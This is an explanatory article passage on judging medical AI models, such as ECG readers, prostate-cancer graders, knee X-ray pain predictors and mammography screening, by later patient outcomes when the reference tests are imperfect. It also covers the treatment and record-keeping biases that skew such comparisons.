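*Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* later repeated the finding with a simpler recording, following 1,007 people for two years. Of those the model flagged, 34.2% had a major cardiac event or died, compared with 11.9% of the others. After adjustment for other risk factors, including ejection fraction, the flagged group's rate was still 1.93 times as high. The link also appeared among people with a normal ejection fraction.

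These studies show that the model provides information beyond the ejection fraction, but not that it measures the heart's present state better than an echocardiogram does. A heart that fails three years later may have been pumping normally on the day of the test, in which case the model made a good forecast but gave the wrong answer to the question it was trained on.

They also compare flagged and unflagged people whom the reference had cleared, whereas a fair test would compare people flagged only by the model with people flagged only by the reference. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* (2025) reports the figures needed for that comparison. Its model screened for a form of heart failure in which the ejection fraction stays normal. The table shows how many patients died of heart disease or were hospitalized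 with heart failure over a median of four years.

| | Model positive | Model negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reference diagnosis: heart failure | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Reference diagnosis: no heart failure | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Where the model and the reference disagreed, these events were five times as common among patients whom only the reference had diagnosed as among those whom only the model had flagged. The outcomes therefore favour the reference, although the model looks impressive on its own, since 3.7% of everyone it flagged had an event, compared with 0.7% of everyone else. The outcomes may favour the reference too strongly, because doctors are probably more likely to record "heart failure" as the reason for an admission when the patient already has that diagnosis.

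### Prostate cancer grades and later deaths

Pathologists use the Gleason system to grade prostate cancer by its growth patterns under a microscope, and sort patients into five grade groups. They disagree with one another in 30% to 50% of cases. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) compares how well an AI's grades and the pathologists' grades predicted who would die of the disease.

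The researchers trained a neural network on 112 million small image patches that pathologists had labelled. The network then measured what percentage of each tumour showed each growth pattern, using patients from a different hospital, in Graz, Austria. A statistical model turned those percentages into a risk score. The main comparison covered 1,517 men who had their prostates removed between 2000 and 2014 and whose original pathology reports gave a grade.

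The researchers compared the AI with the pathologists using the C-index, which is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one who died of the disease sooner had the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5. The C-index was 0.87 for the AI's score and 0.79 for the pathologists' grade groups, a difference of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15). The AI's finer scale explains little of this difference, because the AI's C-index was still 0.85 when the researchers sorted its scores into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists' groups.

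The cases where the AI and the pathologists disagreed support the same conclusion. Pathologists had placed 436 men in the three highest grade groups, and the AI put 181 of them in its two lowest. None of the 181 died of prostate cancer. At the average rate for the whole sample, we would expect about six such deaths.

The AI had learned from pathologists' labels, but training probably averaged out their individual errors, as in the simulations by Richie and colleagues. The AI also measured every slide exhaustively.

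Only 53 of the 1,517 men died of prostate cancer, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers also used deaths from the same hospital to decide how much weight each growth pattern should get, which somewhat favored the AI. This probably doesn't explain the result, because they left out each patient when calculating his score and got similar results when they converted the percentages directly into grade groups.

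The study therefore supports the claim that the AI ranked risk better than the grades in one hospital's routine reports. Wulczyn and colleagues did not compare the AI with specialist pathologists or a panel, and specialists grade more consistently and predict outcomes better than less experienced pathologists.

Later researchers used outcomes to shape the grading system itself. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* (2024) used data from 2,647 patients with at least ten years of follow-up to develop four risk groups. It reports that these groups predicted outcomes better than the existing five. Agreement with experts is still a common test, however, and the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy* cites such agreement as evidence that automated grading works.

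### Training on pain instead of grades

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a five-level scale that dates from the 1950s and was developed in white British populations. In American data, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grades miss.

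In 2021, American researchers tested this by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from 25,049 X-rays. On 1,295 new patients, its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. The gap in pain scores between Black and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the model's predictions instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

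The network could have achieved this by recognising patients' race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. But it also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group. Versions trained on diverse samples explained, on average, 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with 2.3 times for a version trained on an equally large sample with no Black patients.

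Judging by pain favors the network, because it was trained to predict pain, while radiologists grade visible damage. The researchers narrowed this advantage by converting each grade into the pain score that best matched it, but a five-level grade still holds less information than a whole image. The result shows that X-rays contain information about pain that the grades leave out, but not that the grades describe the damage incorrectly.

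Most of the pain scores were recorded at the same time as the X-rays, but the researchers also examined pain at later visits. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose predicted pain was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at those visits. The predictions therefore reflected something that persisted.

They also calculated that using the model's predictions instead of the grades would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. Whether those operations would relieve the pain is unknown, and finding out would require a study in which surgeons acted on the predictions.

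### When treatment or record-keeping tilts the outcome

Doctors act on the reference, and their actions change the outcomes. In the invented example above, suppose the patients whom the clinician diagnosed received a treatment that halved admissions among those who had the disease, from 30% to 15%. Four admissions among the 40 patients whom only the clinician diagnosed would imply that 20 of them had the disease rather than 8. The model's lead would shrink from 80–40 to 68–52. If the treatment worked perfectly, the clinician's correct diagnoses would look like false alarms.

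The same problem could affect the prostate study, since men with high grades were more likely to be considered for radiotherapy after surgery. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among 1,327 men with no known further treatment, and the AI still scored higher (0.85 against 0.77). This is reassuring but not conclusive. The records covered treatment at only one hospital, and selecting untreated men can distort the comparison because doctors partly used the grades to decide whom to treat.

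The problem is harder to dismiss in a newer study of sudden cardiac death. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports that an ECG model flagged 2.2% of a Swedish sample as high-risk, and that this group had a sudden death rate of 7.0% a year. The model outperformed a low ejection fraction, which identified a group of similar size (1.9%). But doctors use the ejection fraction to decide who gets an implanted defibrillator, which prevents some of these deaths. Unless the analysis accounted for implants, the deaths they prevented would have made the ejection fraction look like a worse predictor than it is.

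Sometimes the outcome is a decision based on the reference. *Detection and prognostic stratification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026) followed patients with a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Patients whom an ECG model rated as high risk received an implanted defibrillator or pacing device at 15.2 times the rate of the others and died at 1.87 times the rate. The model was built to detect a low ejection fraction, and doctors consider ejection fraction when choosing implants. The difference in implant rates therefore partly measures agreement with the reference, while the difference in death rates is a more independent check.

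Record-keeping can also favour either the model or the reference. Suppose 10% of patients develop heart failure whether or not the model flagged them, but it is recorded only if a second scan finds it, and 60% of flagged patients have that scan compared with 30% of the others. The records will show heart failure in 6% of flagged patients and 3% of the rest, so flagged patients will appear to have twice the risk. If hospitals instead retest only patients who tested positive on the old test, the bias favours that test, because disease that only the model detected never enters the records and the model's correct warnings count as false alarms. Evaluators can avoid these biases by giving everyone, or a random sample, the same follow-up, or by using outcomes, such as death, that registers record for nearly everyone.

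### Whether using the model helps patients

A randomised trial deals with both problems by randomly assigning people to care with or without the model and following both groups in the same way. It tests the decision to use the model as well as its predictions.

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled three trials of AI-read ECGs with 37,467 participants in the United States, Taiwan and Nigeria. Doctors who received the AI's results found 36% more new cases of low ejection fraction (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or about one extra case for every 204 people screened. In the two trials where doctors chose whom to send for an echocardiogram, they ordered about as many as in ordinary care, which suggests they chose better candidates.

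In the Nigerian trial, every woman in the AI group had an echocardiogram as part of the study, so the scans may have produced some of that group's extra diagnoses, but this trial was much smaller than the other two. Ahmed and colleagues describe the certainty of the main finding as high in their text but low in their summary table. The table gives sound reasons for the low rating, which are that doctors knew which patients had AI results and that the trials differed in their definitions and length of follow-up.

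More diagnoses do not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (2012) explains that the extra cases a new test finds are likely to differ from those doctors already find. To conclude that finding the extra cases helps, an evaluator must assume that these patients are at high enough risk to need treatment and that the treatment works for them as it did in earlier trials. A man with no symptoms whose weak heart shows up only on an AI-read ECG may benefit less from treatment than the patients in those trials did.

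The Swedish MASAI trial came closer to measuring harm to patients. It randomised more than 105,000 women attending breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored the mammograms first, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the AI's marks. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

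The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They include cancers that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. They are usually found through symptoms, whichever group a woman was in.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
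| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, we would expect about 17 interval cancers instead of 82. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably slower-growing. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Both kinds count as successes in the 80.5% figure. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening would suggest that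 many of the extra ones were found early.

The trial supports using AI to save radiologists' time without causing many more missed cancers. Showing that it saves lives would take much longer follow-up.

### Prediction, diagnosis and replacing the reference

A good predictor is not necessarily a good diagnostic test. Age predicts death from many diseases without diagnosing any of them. A correct diagnosis may also predict very little, as when a patient has a mild infection that clears up without treatment. *Clinical examination findings as prognostic factors in low back pain* (2015) notes that a weak link between a physical examination and patients' later recovery does not discredit the examination as a diagnostic test.

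*Tarnished gold* (BMJ, 2012) argues that when the accepted test is poor, it may make sense to judge a new one by what happens to patients, because most diagnoses are shorthand for similar disease processes that lead to similar outcomes.

How well later outcomes can decide between a model and a reference depends on what the reference is for. Doctors use Gleason grades largely to predict how dangerous a cancer is, so later deaths are close to a direct test of a grade's validity. An ejection fraction, however, describes how the heart is pumping now. A model that predicts deaths better may be a valuable addition, but it is not necessarily a better measure of pumping.

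Medicine has little formal guidance on when to replace a reference. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (White, Langendam and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,396 studies, found only 13 that described methods for doing so, and derived a sequence of steps from them: define what the reference is for, show that the current one is imperfect, compare the candidates, and decide whether a change would improve patients' care. Five of the six studies that set a reference for a particular condition combined several tests instead of choosing one new test.

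Combining the model with other tests to form a new reference is less drastic than replacing the reference with the model, but later versions of the model would still be scored partly against an earlier version's judgments. Evaluators would need to keep following some patients' outcomes to find errors carried over into the new reference.
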